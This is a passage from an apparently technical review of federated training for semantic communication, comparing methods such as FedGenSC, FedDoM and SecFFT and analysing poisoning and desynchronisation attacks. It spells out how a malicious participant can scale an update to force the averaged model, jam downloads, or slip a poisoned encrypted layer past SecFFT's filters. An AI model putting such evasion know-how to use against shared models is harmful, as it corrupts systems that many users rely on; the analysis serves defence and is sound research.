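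Averaging can repair this. If both cars have equally many examples, the averaged model gives "brake" a 22% probability of being "go", down from 27% at the start of the round. If A has nine times as many examples as B, the probability is 45%. The averaged decoder then still reads "brake" correctly on a clean channel, but with little margin for noise.

The average is helpful here because averaging two shifts also averages the points that they produce. This stops being true when an encoder has several layers. Suppose that each of two layers in A's encoder passes its two numbers on unchanged, while in B's encoder the first layer swaps them and the second swaps them back. Both encoders send "brake" as (1, 0) and "go" as (0, 1), so they agree completely. In the averaged encoder, however, every weight in both layers is one half:

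½ [1 0; 0 1] + ½ [0 1; 1 0] = [½ ½; ½ ½]

This encoder is the average of two networks that use the same meanings, yet it sends both words as (½, ½), on the border between them. The receiver therefore can't tell which word was sent.

A complete swap is unlikely within one round because the participants start from the same weights, unlike networks trained separately from scratch. The risk grows as participants train more between averages. *Closing the Semantic-Edge Gap* (Kamath, Mathur and colleagues, 2026), a review of small language models for wireless devices, states without qualification that when two clients represent the same concept differently, federated averaging yields an embedding that accurately represents neither client's version. In these examples, the averaged model ranges from better than the starting model to useless, so the claim needs measurements to support it.

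Nguyen and colleagues define participants' drift as the average distance between their parameters and the global ones. A server can easily compute this distance, but it doesn't measure meaning. The two encoders in the swap example are far apart by this definition even though they send identical signals.

### Experiments on small computers

*Privacy is What We Care About* (2019) reports an early hardware experiment on the effect of uneven data, in which five Raspberry Pi 4 computers trained an image classifier on MNIST digits. With IID data and the longest of four local training settings, the system reached 95% accuracy in as few as 6 rounds. In the non-IID version, each computer had only two of the ten digits, and the experimenters lowered the target to 85%. More local training then reduced the number of rounds only moderately, which the paper attributes to the individual models diverging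 further as each makes more updates before averaging. The experiment measured classification accuracy, though, and did not pair one model's encoder with another's decoder over a communication link.

Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Oriented Semantic Communication Via Federated Learning*, trained a semantic communication system on clusters of Raspberry Pis. Larger models on edge servers help train small models on the devices through feature alignment and knowledge distillation (training a small network to imitate a larger one). In their abstract, they report better image classification and reconstruction than existing methods, with much less communication.

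Kamath and colleagues cite this experiment as direct evidence that federated averaging fails on non-IID data. They say that it used both Raspberry Pi and Jetson boards, and that accuracy fell on non-IID splits, though SNR-adaptive training partly offset the loss. They give no figures for the loss, and Xiang and colleagues mention neither Jetson boards nor such a loss in their abstract. Even if accuracy fell as the review describes, the difference in size between the device and server models could also be a cause, not just uneven data. The experiment is good evidence that small computers can do this kind of training, but it is only weak evidence of how far the training moves endpoints apart.

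Some simulations show little or no loss. *Federated Learning Enhanced by Feature Reconstruction for Semantic Communication Module Updates* (2025) compares IID and non-IID training for image transmission on CIFAR-10 and finds comparable picture quality. Some participants send full parameter updates while others help to align features, and training is steadier when the two groups are of similar size. The task may also matter. Pictures of dogs and lorries share edges, colours and textures, so a participant that has only dog pictures still learns much of what it needs to reproduce a lorry, whereas a classifier trained without lorries does not learn that category.

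### When the two ends hold different copies

After a round, every participant that downloads the new model has the same encoder and decoder, so a poor average gives them all the same error. The sender and receiver can disagree only if they use different versions of the model.

The simplest cause is a missed download. Suppose that each round rotates the shared latent space by 6 degrees, with the encoder and decoder turning together. Devices that download every update continue to communicate correctly. A receiver that misses seven rounds is 42 degrees behind, and on a clean channel it still decodes every message correctly. After an eighth missed round it is 48 degrees behind, past the 45-degree border, and it decodes every "brake" as "go". Two devices that missed the same eight rounds would still decode each other's messages correctly, because the errors come from a mismatch between versions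 rather than from their age.

A device can also fall out of step if it communicates using its locally trained copy of the model before the server has averaged it. Choosing only some devices to train in each round may lengthen this drift. *Client Selection Strategies for Federated Semantic Communications in Heterogeneous IoT Networks* (2025) describes a system with ten clients and a fixed budget of 30 training passes per round, divided among the selected clients. If the budget is divided equally, selecting three clients instead of all ten raises each one's training from three passes to ten. The clients left out can stay up to date if they still download the averaged model.

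Designers may send only part of the model to save bandwidth. In *An Efficient Federated Learning Framework for Training Semantic Communication System* (2023), the semantic encoder takes up 55 megabytes and the decoder 53, so a client that uploaded both in each of the 100 rounds would send almost 11 gigabytes. The paper therefore compares full updates with partial ones. Partial updates are safe if the parts left out still fit the parts that change. If the server averages the encoders but each receiver keeps its old decoder, a rotation of the encoder causes the same misreading as a missed round.

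Other designs keep some layers local on purpose. The one in *Semantic Communication in Dynamic Channel Scenarios* (2025) shares most parameters but lets each client keep an auxiliary part of its encoder and a preprocessing part of its decoder, so that these can adapt to local radio conditions. If B is a shared part and P_k is client k's local part, the client's encoder computes

E_k(x) = P_k(B(x))

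After the server replaces B with a new version, and until client k trains again, P_k receives inputs it wasn't trained on. Two clients with the same B can also send different signals for the same scene, because P_1 and P_2 differ. This does no harm if each client sends only to a decoder trained with its own P, but the endpoints are no longer interchangeable.

*Decentralized Federated Learning for Heterogeneous Multi-Task Semantic Communication* (2026) removes the server as well. Each client averages its model with its neighbours', giving more weight to those with semantically similar tasks. This should protect clients from irrelevant updates. It also means that no step gives every client the same model, and that clients with the least similar tasks influence each other least.

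### FedGenSC

*FedGenSC* (Abou Fares, Al Kakoun and colleagues, 2026) presents the system that deals most directly with drift between honest participants. It defines semantic drift as a side effect of local training. Each client's encoder adapts to its own data, so the same word can end up in different regions of the latent space for different clients. A shared model may then produce representations that suit none of them.

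Their baseline trains DeepSC, the text system described earlier, by federated learning. FedGenSC adds a small generator network between the semantic encoder and the channel encoder. The generator takes the average of a sentence's word representations, the current SNR, and a reference vector from a shared bank. It computes one correction and adds it to every word's representation before transmission.

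To build the bank, each client groups its sentence representations into 20 clusters and sends the cluster centres to the server. Each centre has 128 numbers, so a client sends 2,560 numbers per round, which don't directly reveal any sentences. The server combines the centres from all clients and returns the whole bank. For each sentence, the client picks the centre closest in direction to the sentence's representation. This gives clients with different data a common set of reference points.

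A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish corrected representations from the originals, and the generator learns to make the two indistinguishable. Each client trains a new discriminator in every round and discards it afterwards, because discriminators trained on different data learn incompatible boundaries and averaging them works poorly. The server averages only the codecs and the generators. It gives a generator more weight if its client's SNR is typical, its corrections are small, and its cluster centres point in nearly the same direction as the overall average.

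The experiment ran for 50 rounds with 10 clients, sentences from the European Parliament and a simulated fading channel. The table gives BLEU-1 scores, which count only single-word matches.

| System | Data | 0 dB | 6 dB | 12 dB | 18 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | IID | 0.170 | 0.277 | 0.424 | 0.510 |
| Baseline | Non-IID | 0.158 | 0.217 | 0.330 | 0.440 |
| FedGenSC | IID | 0.359 | 0.494 | 0.563 | 0.592 |
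| FedGenSC | Non-IID | 0.427 | 0.603 | 0.672 | 0.696 |
| FedGenSC without the bank | Non-IID | 0.150 | 0.224 | 0.401 | 0.550 |
| FedGenSC without the SNR input | Non-IID | 0.161 | 0.305 | 0.491 | 0.610 |
| FedGenSC with averaged discriminators | Non-IID | 0.155 | 0.230 | 0.352 | 0.434 |

Non-IID data lowers the baseline's score by 22% at 6 decibels and by 31% at 9 decibels, where the relative loss is largest. At 0 decibels the loss is only 7%, presumably because noise already destroys most of the words.

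### Does the shared bank cure drift?

FedGenSC scores 0.603 at 6 decibels with the bank and 0.224, close to the baseline, without it. On a first reading, the bank appears to solve the problem, and Abou Fares and colleagues present the difference as the benefit of addressing semantic drift.

The size of the improvement counts against that reading. Moving from IID to non-IID data lowered the baseline's score by 0.06 at 6 decibels, and that loss includes every effect of uneven data, not just drift. Eliminating drift would therefore recover at most 0.06. FedGenSC gains 0.39, more than six times as much, so most of the gain must come from something else.

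FedGenSC also scores higher on non-IID data than on IID data at every SNR, with 0.603 against 0.494 at 6 decibels. If drift were the main obstacle and the bank removed it, the two scores should be about equal. Abou Fares and colleagues suggest that varied data may act as a stronger regulariser, discouraging the networks from fitting their training examples too closely. Easier test sentences are a less likely explanation because they would also have helped the baseline, whose score fell.

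The reduced versions don't isolate drift either. The SNR input has nothing to do with differences between clients' data, yet removing it halves the score at 6 decibels. At 0 decibels, removing any one of the three components lowers the score to between 0.150 and 0.161, about the level of the baseline. The components evidently depend on each other when the channel is poor, so the drop from removing one doesn't measure the problem that component was meant to solve.

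Abou Fares and colleagues acknowledge that extra model capacity may explain part of the gain. The generator has about 296,000 parameters, less than 5% of DeepSC's count. Capacity alone can't explain the result at 6 decibels, because the version without the bank still has a generator and gains almost nothing. But at 18 decibels, that version keeps 43% of the improvement over the baseline.

It is also unclear why the generator helps so much. Its loss has one term that penalises large corrections and another that rewards corrected representations for resembling the originals. A generator that changed nothing would satisfy both. The benefit may instead arise in the first phase of each round, when the codec trains with the correction in place. Adding the same sentence-level vector to every word might, for instance, help the decoder recover words that the channel has damaged, whether or not the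 clients had drifted.

The most basic limitation is that BLEU only compares the sentence entering a link with the sentence coming out, so two clients could have completely different private codes and both score perfectly with their own decoders. To measure drift, the experimenters would have to compare the ten encoders on shared anchor sentences after local training, with and without the bank, and pair each encoder with the other clients' decoders. The published results include neither comparison. They support the claim that FedGenSC improves transmission on non-IID data, but they don't show whether it keeps the clients' representations aligned.

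### Shared centres for each class

*Federated Contrastive Learning for Personalized Semantic Communication* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method that constrains the representations more directly. Each client has its own encoder, and the server never averages the encoders, so their designs can differ. Clients send features and labels to a base station, which trains a decoder for each client, averages the decoders into one, and returns the gradients needed to train the encoders.

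A further network at the base station produces a centre for each class, such as "dog" or "lorry". It learns to place each centre near the clients' average features for that class and away from those for other classes. Every client's loss then includes the penalty

λ · ‖f − F_c‖²

where f is the received feature vector for an example, F_c is the centre for its class and λ is an adjustable weight. If one client exchanged its codes for "brake" and "go", this term would penalise it on every example. A common decoder that has to read all the encoders adds to the pressure.

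In simulations with CIFAR-10 and 20 clients, Wang and colleagues report that the method outperformed FedProto, which averages the clients' class centres, by 12.75%, and federated averaging by 38.55%. At 9 decibels, they report accuracy 25% above FedProto's and 66% above that of federated averaging. In their plot of the received features at 5 decibels, the classes form more distinct clusters than under either alternative. The plot comes closer to examining the representations than a BLEU score does, but it uses t-SNE, which flattens many dimensions into two and distorts distances, so it can't show how far apart two clients' features for the same class are. The method also needs a class label for every training example, so it can't be used directly on free text.

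### One average for photographs and sketches

Nguyen and colleagues studied clients whose pictures differ in style. They gave each of ten clients only one kind of picture from the PACS dataset, which contains photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches, and trained for 500 rounds.

The FedDoM method makes two changes to federated averaging. First, each client computes the average feature vector of its pictures, and the server averages these vectors into a global one. Each client then adds the squared difference between its own average and the global one to its loss. Second, the server averages the models within each kind of picture before averaging across kinds, so sketches have a weight of one quarter however many there are.

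The second change matters most when one kind of picture dominates the training data. In the more uneven of the two experiments, sketches made up 62% of the training pictures. The table shows each kind's weight under federated averaging, which follows from the picture counts, and the image quality at an SNR of 1 decibel.

| Kind of picture | Training pictures | Weight under FedAvg | PSNR, FedAvg | PSNR, FedDoM |
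|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 268 | 10.5% | 20.1 dB | 24.0 dB |
| Art painting | 328 | 12.9% | 20.2 dB | 24.1 dB |
| Cartoon | 375 | 14.7% | 21.8 dB | 24.7 dB |
| Sketch | 1,572 | 61.8% | 31.5 dB | 30.1 dB |

FedDoM improved the three smaller groups by 2.9 to 3.9 decibels and made sketches 1.4 decibels worse. With less uneven data the benefit was small. FedDoM's average quality was 28.24 decibels, compared with 27.74 for federated averaging and 28.19 for MOON, a method that keeps each client's features close to those of the global model.

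These results show that the choice of weights determines whose pictures the common model serves well. They provide less evidence about alignment, because Nguyen and colleagues tried weights of 1, 1.5 and 2 for the alignment term but not zero, so its effect can't be separated from that of the new averaging rule. The term also fails to detect some serious disagreements because it compares only averages. If one client sends "brake" as (1, 0) and "go" as (0, 1), and another does the reverse, both have an average of (½, ½) when the words are equally common. The penalty would be zero even though each client would misread every message from the other.

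### Shared layers with a private last step

A designer can give the receiver a separate decoder for each sender instead of making all the representations alike. *Federated Learning for Semantic Communications over Multiple Access Channels* (Sagduyu, Erpek and Shi, 2026) uses this design for several transmitters that send at the same time. The transmitters share the encoder layers that extract features from a picture, and the server averages these layers, weighted by how much training data each transmitter has. Each transmitter keeps its own last layer, which turns the features into radio symbols.

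One experiment tested two transmitters on CIFAR-10, one with 1,000 training pictures and the other with 50,000. With 10 complex numbers per picture and an SNR of 20 decibels, federated training raised the first transmitter's accuracy from 39.0% to 73.5% compared with training alone, but lowered the second's from 80.8% to 77.7%. At 10 decibels, the first rose from 37.0% to 69.9%, while the second fell from 77.2% to 71.9%. With 100 complex numbers per picture, the second transmitter lost less than 1.5 percentage points of accuracy at either SNR.

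The averaging formula gives the larger dataset 98% of the weight, so the smaller participant gains mostly by adopting the other's feature extractor. This result is useful for devices with little data, but it doesn't test conflicting data, because the experiment varied the number of pictures but not the mixture of classes. The design avoids disagreement only at this one receiver. A different receiver would need a decoder trained for each transmitter's private last layer and would have to know which transmitter sent each message.

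### Training with the actual receivers

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized federated learning for semantic communication with collaborative fine-tuning*, make the match between endpoints an explicit goal. They observe that an encoder has to suit both the data that its user sends and the decoders of the people who receive it, while a decoder has to suit its own set of senders. Their method, FineFed, starts with ordinary federated training of one global model. It then alternates between two steps:

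1. Each receiver gives a copy of its decoder to the users who send to it. The decoders stay fixed while each sender adjusts its encoder, treating every receiver as a separate task.
2. The encoders stay fixed while the senders to a given user jointly adjust that user's decoder.

The loss is computed on the pairs that will communicate, so it directly penalises a sender when one of its receivers misreads its signals. Averaging features or parameters doesn't provide this direct penalty. Wu and colleagues report that FineFed improved the average performance of federated models by 1% to 7%, bringing it closer to that of models trained centrally on everyone's data. The modest gain suggests that the global model in their experiments already worked fairly well for most pairs. However, an average can hide large improvements in a few pairs, or a rare message that a single pair kept misreading.

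Matching encoders to decoders pair by pair takes more work as the number of connections grows. Ten users who all send to one another form 90 sender–receiver pairs, and a thousand users form almost a million. *Semantic Communication Meets Heterogeneous Network* (2025) calls it impractical for one user to tailor encoders or decoders to all the others, and notes that base stations are better served by a single encoder that many different personal decoders can read. Pairwise matching therefore suits small groups with stable membership. Even in those groups, when one user's decoder changes, the senders who tuned their encoders to the old version must get the new copy and tune again, or their own endpoints become stale.

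## What can a malicious participant do to federated training, and what keeps it out?

The federated methods described so far rely on participants being honest and on their updates arriving. Federated averaging checks neither, and the server can't inspect the participants' private data. A malicious participant can therefore alter its data or its update. Someone who controls part of the network can also interfere without joining the training, by choosing which updates arrive and when.

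### Data, updates and deliveries

Suppose ten cars with equally many examples jointly train the braking system from the relabelling example, and one car relabels all its "brake" scenes as "go". If the server averages often, the outcome is close to training on the pooled data, in which 10% of the "brake" scenes are now labelled "go". The border between "brake" and "go" then moves from 30 to 28.9 metres. One car in ten can't do much more than this through its data, unless it holds most of the examples of some rare scene, so that few honest examples offset its false ones.

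*XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) reports that earlier studies found data poisoning does little to lower the accuracy of a federated model. This is only partly reassuring for a warning system, because overall accuracy barely changes when poisoning affects only one rare message.

Model poisoning removes the limit, because the attacker can send parameters that no training produced. Let θ_g be the current model and θ* the model that the attacker wants everyone to have. If the other nine cars' models have almost stopped changing, the attacker sends

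θ_m = θ_g + 10(θ* − θ_g)

and the average of all ten is θ*. For example, θ* could combine an encoder rotated by 50 degrees with the original decoder. One round later, every car sends "brake" as a signal that every car decodes as "go". The attacker could also exaggerate how many examples it has, since federated averaging uses that number as a weight. A car that reports nine times as many examples as each of the others gets half of the total weight.

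A server with some protection is harder to attack. According to Mouri and colleagues, an attacker usually needs to control about 20% of participants, or 200,000 devices in a system with a million. Many semantic communication experiments have only ten clients, so two would be enough.

An attacker on the network can do harm without sending false data or false parameters. In the earlier example, a receiver that missed eight rounds of downloads decoded every "brake" as "go". An attacker who jams one car's downloads for eight rounds causes the same error, even if every update is honest. Chen and colleagues list replay, reordering and selective dropping of packets among the threats to digital semantic communication, and warn that an out-of-step codebook leads to systematic misinterpretation. Replay is a particular problem for authentication because an old codebook still has a valid signature, so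 the receiver accepts it unless the signature also covers a version number or a date.

An attacker who blocks uploads can stop averaging from repairing a faulty model. In the earlier example, the motorway car misread "brake" until the server averaged its model with the one from the car in the traffic jam. If an attacker drops the second car's upload, the server has only the motorway car's faulty model and distributes it to everyone.

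Meng and colleagues describe how slow links can cause edge servers to miss a round's deadline and drop out. They consider such events rare but potentially severe, and call them "attacks against communication bottlenecks", although ordinary congestion would cause them too.

| What the attacker interferes with | What reaches the server | Result at the endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Its own training data | An update honestly computed from false examples | All share the same error |
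| Its own update | Parameters chosen by the attacker | All share the same error |
| Another participant's upload | Honest updates, with one missing | All share a model that neglects the missing participant's data |
| Another participant's download | Nothing unusual | Sender and receiver hold different versions |

Usually, only interference with downloads makes the two ends disagree, and a server that checks only uploads cannot detect it. Designs in which clients keep some layers private are an exception, because poisoned shared layers may fit some clients' private layers worse than others'.

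### Has anyone carried out a federated desynchronisation attack?

When Zhang and colleagues first mention this attack in their survey, they cite no source. Later, they cite three publications when they explain that attackers may exploit update delays, partial synchronisation or version mismatches to make endpoints interpret identical representations differently.

Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) attack the text entering a trained system in *Adversarial Attacks Against Shared Knowledge Interpretation in Semantic Communications*, according to Naqvi and Sohn's *A study on cyber attack targeted for semantic communication systems*. The attacker knows the model's parameters and uses its gradients to find small changes in the input that distort what the receiver understands. On SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, strong perturbation lowered BLEU from 0.72 to 0.46, and training on perturbed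 examples only partly restored performance. In this account, the attack changes the input but leaves the encoder and decoder unchanged, so the system works normally again once the attacker stops.

*Synchronizing LLM-based semantic knowledge bases via secure federated fine-tuning in semantic communication* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes a defence called SecFFT. Li and colleagues argue that poisoning could widen the gap between clients' knowledge bases, but they do not demonstrate it. Their threat model includes one adversary who eavesdrops on messages and another who makes a client upload harmful parameters. They assume that the system is secure against everything else, including interference with deliveries.

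The remaining citation is a 2024 magazine article by Ren and colleagues, *Knowledge base enabled semantic communication: A generative perspective*. Its title suggests an overview of a design approach rather than an attack experiment.

In 2024, Guo and colleagues described the related attack on knowledge bases, in which an attacker disrupts network connections and can then delay, modify or destroy parts of a knowledge base without detection. They wrote that this attack and the defences against it "remain unexplored" in semantic communication. The newer survey doesn't appear to cite any work that changes that assessment. The federated desynchronisation attack is best regarded as a plausible threat that researchers have named but apparently not yet carried out on a semantic communication system.

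The attack hasn't been demonstrated, but it needn't be difficult, since jamming a download takes no knowledge of neural networks. Zhang and colleagues point out that ordinary drift can produce similar effects, which would make a real attack hard to recognise. The harm depends on how far an actual system's mapping moves between versions. The example of missed downloads used an invented figure of 6 degrees per round. If a trained system settled to moving a hundredth of a degree per round, a receiver could miss thousands of updates without harm.

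### Learning from a simulated attacker

Researchers have studied poisoned participants more than interrupted deliveries. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning Based Data Poisoning Attacks Defense*, the 2024 work on clients that jointly train one decoder, treats the problem as a game between the reinforcement-learning attack described earlier and a detector. Its framework, DPAD-MUSC, trains the detector on samples from a conditional generative adversarial network, which learns to make realistic samples of a requested kind and here follows the attack's policy. The detector then excludes flagged data from the decoder's training.

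In simulations with plain channel noise, the optimised attacks lowered accuracy more and evaded detection more often than the alternatives. This makes the detector's advantage over five existing methods more meaningful, because a detector can look good when the attacks it is tested against are weak.

The detector's weakness is that it learns from attacks with only one aim. An attacker who wants to change a single rare command, and doesn't need to lower overall accuracy, might produce samples that look quite different. All clients in the game also share one decoder, so it covers errors they have in common, not disagreement between receivers.

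### Testing each participant's model

A server can also test what each model does. *Trustworthy Semantic Communication for Vehicular Networks* (2025) proposes this for vehicles that jointly train an encoder and decoder. Some vehicles may upload poisoned gradients (directions in which to change the model's parameters). The server first builds an evaluation dataset. In each round, it sends the current model to the vehicles, which train it on their own data and upload gradients. Before combining the gradients, the server runs the evaluation data through the model that each vehicle's gradients produce and measures how well the output preserves the meaning of the input.

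This comes closer to the real concern than comparing parameters does, because it would expose a model that turns "brake" into "go". But as an average score, it can hide the loss of one rare message. It would also miss a backdoor unless the dataset happened to contain the trigger.

Testing complete models can also miss damage that appears only after averaging, as the earlier example of two swapped layers shows. Suppose six of ten cars have the encoder without swaps, and four malicious cars upload the one that swaps its numbers and then swaps them back. All ten encoders get the same score on any test. But when the server averages each layer, the resulting encoder sends "brake" as (0.52, 0.48) and "go" as (0.48, 0.52). The distance between the two points falls from 1.41 to less than 0.1, so a little noise turns one word into the other.

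The server could prevent this by also testing the combined model before releasing it. It could also compare the uploaded parameters, which would immediately show that four cars' parameters differ from those of the other six.

### Median and distance-based aggregation

Robust aggregation rules make such comparisons to try to limit the influence of Byzantine participants, meaning those that may behave arbitrarily.

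Suppose four honest clients upload the values 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 for one parameter, and an attacker uploads 101. The attacker's upload alone raises the average from 1.0 to 21. The median, or middle value, is 1.0, and would stay there even if the attacker uploaded a million. A trimmed mean that discards the highest and lowest values before averaging gives 1.03.

In a network with millions of parameters, the server can take the median of each parameter separately, or it can treat each upload as one long vector and measure distances between vectors. A rule called Krum keeps only the upload with the smallest total distance to the others. Other rules limit the length of an update, which would weaken the attack that multiplies its change by ten. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *EnCAgg* that such methods are simple and efficient, but that excluding many clients can make the shared model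 less representative.

Median and distance rules depend on most clients being honest and on the honest clients' uploads being similar. Even under favourable conditions, these rules offer limited assurance, because attackers have repeatedly defeated robust aggregation rules by adapting their updates to look ordinary.

### How SecFFT works

SecFFT applies these ideas to semantic communication. Its knowledge base is a language model. Every client has a copy, and Li and colleagues synchronise the copies by federated training.

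Sending a whole language model in every round would be expensive. SecFFT therefore uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights W and adds a small correction:

W_new = W + BA

B and A are narrow matrices with far fewer numbers than W. Clients also freeze A, so they train and exchange only B. A key management centre gives out the cryptographic keys in advance, and each round then proceeds as follows:

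1. Each client trains its own B on local data.
2. The client encrypts the part of B that belongs to the last attention layer and leaves the earlier layers readable. Li and colleagues chose the last layer because they expect it to hold the most abstract information about meaning, and encrypting everything would take too long.
3. The client attaches an authentication code, computed from the message and a secret key. The server recomputes the code and rejects the message if the two differ.
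4. The server takes the median of the readable layers at every position. It calculates each client's squared distance from this median and keeps the k closest clients.
5. The server averages the uploads of those clients. The encryption allows this without decryption, because multiplying two encrypted numbers gives an encryption of their sum.
6. Each client checks and decrypts the result, then mixes it with its own matrix instead of replacing it.

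The last step follows the rule

B_new = αB_global + (1 − α)B_local

Here α is the correlation between B_global and B_local, with negative values set to zero. If the two matrices follow the same pattern, α is close to 1 and the client adopts the global version. If they are unrelated, α is near 0 and the client keeps its own. Li and colleagues expect a poisoned average to have little in common with an honest client's matrix, so the client would mostly ignore it.

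The authentication code keeps outsiders from inserting or altering uploads. *CATFL* (2023) also applies authentication to federated learning for semantic communication. But authentication only verifies where an update came from, so a genuine participant that has turned malicious can still authenticate a poisoned update. SecFFT relies on the distance test and the mixing rule for that case.

Neither protection would stop a malicious client that uploads ordinary early layers and a harmful last layer. The server would select this client because the distance test covers only the readable layers, and the last layer is encrypted. Li and colleagues consider that layer the most important for meaning.

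The mixing rule might keep out the harmful layer, depending on how clients apply it. If they calculate a separate α for each layer, an unfamiliar last layer gets little weight. A single α for the whole model could let it through. RoBERTa-base, the language model that Li and colleagues used, has twelve layers. If eleven match perfectly, the last has every sign reversed, and all contribute equally, the correlation falls only from 1 to 0.83. The client would then give the poisoned layer a weight of 83%.

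Correlation is also unaffected by scale. The client's own matrix multiplied by ten has a correlation of exactly 1 with the original, so the client would adopt it completely. The distance test would detect a change of that size in the early layers, but not in the encrypted layer.

Li and colleagues set k according to the server's computing resources, which are unrelated to the number of attackers. If 80 of 100 clients are honest, the server must accept at least ten malicious uploads when k is 90 and reject at least 30 honest ones when k is 50.

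### What the figure of 98.4% measures

Li and colleagues tested SecFFT with 100 clients and 10 communication rounds on four datasets from GLUE, a standard collection of language tasks. The tasks are to decide whether a film review is positive or negative (SST-2), whether two sentences mean the same thing (MRPC), whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), and whether a sentence answers a question (QNLI). The researchers varied how unevenly the data was distributed across clients.

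At the middle level of unevenness, SecFFT reached 98.4% of the performance of ordinary federated LoRA, averaged over the four tasks. Excluding RTE, where SecFFT slightly outperformed the ordinary method, the average was 97.0%. Li and colleagues suggest that the RTE result may come from rounding during encryption and the instability of training on small datasets. On the other three tasks, SecFFT reached 99.9% of the performance of a version that also freezes A but has no security measures, so most of the loss seems to come from training fewer parameters rather than from the protections.

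None of the runs they describe included an attacker. They compared SecFFT with unprotected methods on honest clients, then varied the LoRA rank (the width of B), the number of training passes and the batch size. The 98.4% is therefore the share of performance kept with the protections on and no attacker present. A filter that let every poisoned update through could produce a similar figure. In *Correction* (2025), Li, He and colleagues added an omitted funder and changed nothing in the method or results.

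The tests also did not involve communication between endpoints. Each task has a few possible answers, and the score is how often the model chooses the right one. A test of synchronisation would have one client encode a sentence and another decode it. Li and colleagues state that their clients can act as transmitters and receivers, but the reported scores don't measure how well any pair would communicate.

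Encryption also made the ten rounds take considerably longer, and encrypted parameters need more data to transmit. Li and colleagues consider this acceptable because clients synchronise far less often than they send messages. That is reasonable for a knowledge base that changes occasionally, but less so for one that has to follow changing conditions, because a slower round keeps old and new versions in use side by side for longer.

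### When security keeps honest endpoints apart

A distance-based filter flags unusual updates as suspicious, but in federated training an unusual update may come from an honest participant that is the only one to have seen a certain situation.

Suppose five honest clients upload 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 3.0 for the same parameter. The last might be a car in a snowy region, where safe braking distances are longer. The median is 1.0, so a server that keeps only the four values closest to the median drops that car's upload and distributes an average of 1.0 instead of 1.4. An attacker could also upload 3.0, and no rule based only on these five numbers could tell the two cases apart.

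The same car will probably be furthest from the median in the next round too, because it still drives in snow. It can download every update and have no influence on what the shared model learns. If it adopts the average, it uses the same mapping as the other cars, but that mapping doesn't suit its roads.

*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2026) also notes that malicious clients are a greater problem when participants' data differ. It proposes adjusting each client's weight during training instead of fixing it beforehand. *EnCAgg* starts from a few clients that the server knows to be honest. It groups updates that lie close together, then generates artificial updates around the edge of the honest group, which can connect it to honest outliers that the first grouping left out. The method outperformed the alternatives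 in experiments on images and news recommendation. In a communication system, someone would have to establish which devices are honest, and the trusted group might not include a car in the snow.

SecFFT's mixing rule creates a second conflict. Suppose the car in the snow has a local value of 3.0, the global value is 1.0 and α is 0.1. The new value is

0.1 × 1.0 + 0.9 × 3.0 = 2.8

The car keeps 90% of its own parameters and stays almost as far from the others as before. If local training moves it back to 3.0 before every round, it will never get closer than 2.8. This may help its own predictions, but the exchange was meant to synchronise knowledge bases.

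The effect isn't limited to unusual clients. Under SecFFT, unlike ordinary federated averaging, two clients i and j with the same α still differ after a round by

(1 − α)(B_i − B_j)

Clients keep a tenth of their difference when α is 0.9 and nine tenths when it is 0.1. Uneven data lowers the correlations, so clients keep more of their differences when those differences are largest. In Li and colleagues' experiments, performance on SST-2 and QNLI fell significantly when the data was most uneven. They attribute this to the difficulty of handling varied data with few trainable parameters. The mixing rule could also have contributed, but they did not run SecFFT without it.

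An attacker could exploit this caution. Suppose a poisoned upload passes the server's filter and distorts the global average so much that α drops from 0.9 to 0.1 at every honest client. The clients largely reject the poison, but each also falls back on its own matrix, so the difference between any two of them becomes nine times as large. The attack then moves the clients apart instead of giving them all the same error. This follows from the formula, not from an observed attack, but widening the gap between clients is one of the goals that Li and colleagues give their adversary.

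SecFFT limits how much harm this can do because all clients share the frozen language model and the frozen matrix A. Even a client with an α of zero has most of its parameters in common with the others. These shared parameters may be enough to keep "brake" from being decoded as "go". Testing each client's encoder with the other clients' decoders, at different values of α, would show whether they are.

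## What happens when deployed endpoints keep learning?

Many designs let a sender or receiver keep learning after deployment because roads, weather and radio conditions change. Zhang and colleagues point out in their survey that this gives someone more time to influence what signals mean. Honest updates are also risky, because an endpoint that learns alone may no longer match its partner, just as a car that misses federated downloads no longer matches the other cars.

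### When one end changes first

Suppose a planned update turns the encoder and decoder of the two-word code by 48 degrees. Every message keeps its meaning if both switch at the same moment, but if the encoder switches first, the old decoder reads "brake" as "go", as in the 50-degree example.

If the decoder switches first, the receiver instead reads every message as "brake". The decoder's reference points now lie at 48 degrees for "brake" and 138 degrees for "go", but the old encoder still sends "go" at 90 degrees, which is 42 degrees from the "brake" point and 48 from the "go" point. A car that stops for no reason is usually safer than one that fails to stop, but a designer can't rely on updating decoders first, because an update that rotates the code the other way swaps the two errors.

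Even a short gap between the two updates can matter, because a car that sends ten messages a second sends 36,000 in an hour. *Semantic Communication Meets Heterogeneous Network* notes that updating a point-to-point link requires both ends to take part and synchronise. They could do this by keeping both the old and new versions for a while and marking each message with a version number. This takes some memory and a few bits per message, and it works only if the new version eventually reaches both ends.

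Changing only the encoder can be harmless if it is trained with the existing decoder. *Improved Nonlinear Transform Source-Channel Coding to Catalyze Semantic Communications* (2023) adjusts the signal and part of the encoder for each picture while the decoder stays fixed. The loss includes the error in the decoded picture, so it penalises changes that the fixed decoder would decode badly. If the encoder is trained with a new decoder instead, the loss does not penalise changes that the existing decoder would decode badly.

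Two other designs avoid the problem in different ways. *Toward Adaptive Semantic Communications* (2022) sends updated decoder parameters along with the data so the receiver can decode it, though this uses bandwidth. In *Deep Learning-Enabled Semantic Communication Systems with Task-Unaware Transmitter and Dynamic Data* (2022), the sender adapts to new data by training a network locally on a few examples, without contacting the receiver.

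### Forgotten meanings and moved meanings

When a receiver stops decoding "brake" correctly, the cause may be forgetting or mismatch. Forgetting occurs when training on new examples destroys what a network learned from old ones. In their work on the VLM-CSC system, Jiang, Tang and colleagues list "catastrophic forgetting" among the main difficulties for image links in changing environments. Mismatch occurs when the encoder still distinguishes the old meaning but sends it in a form that the receiver decodes incorrectly.

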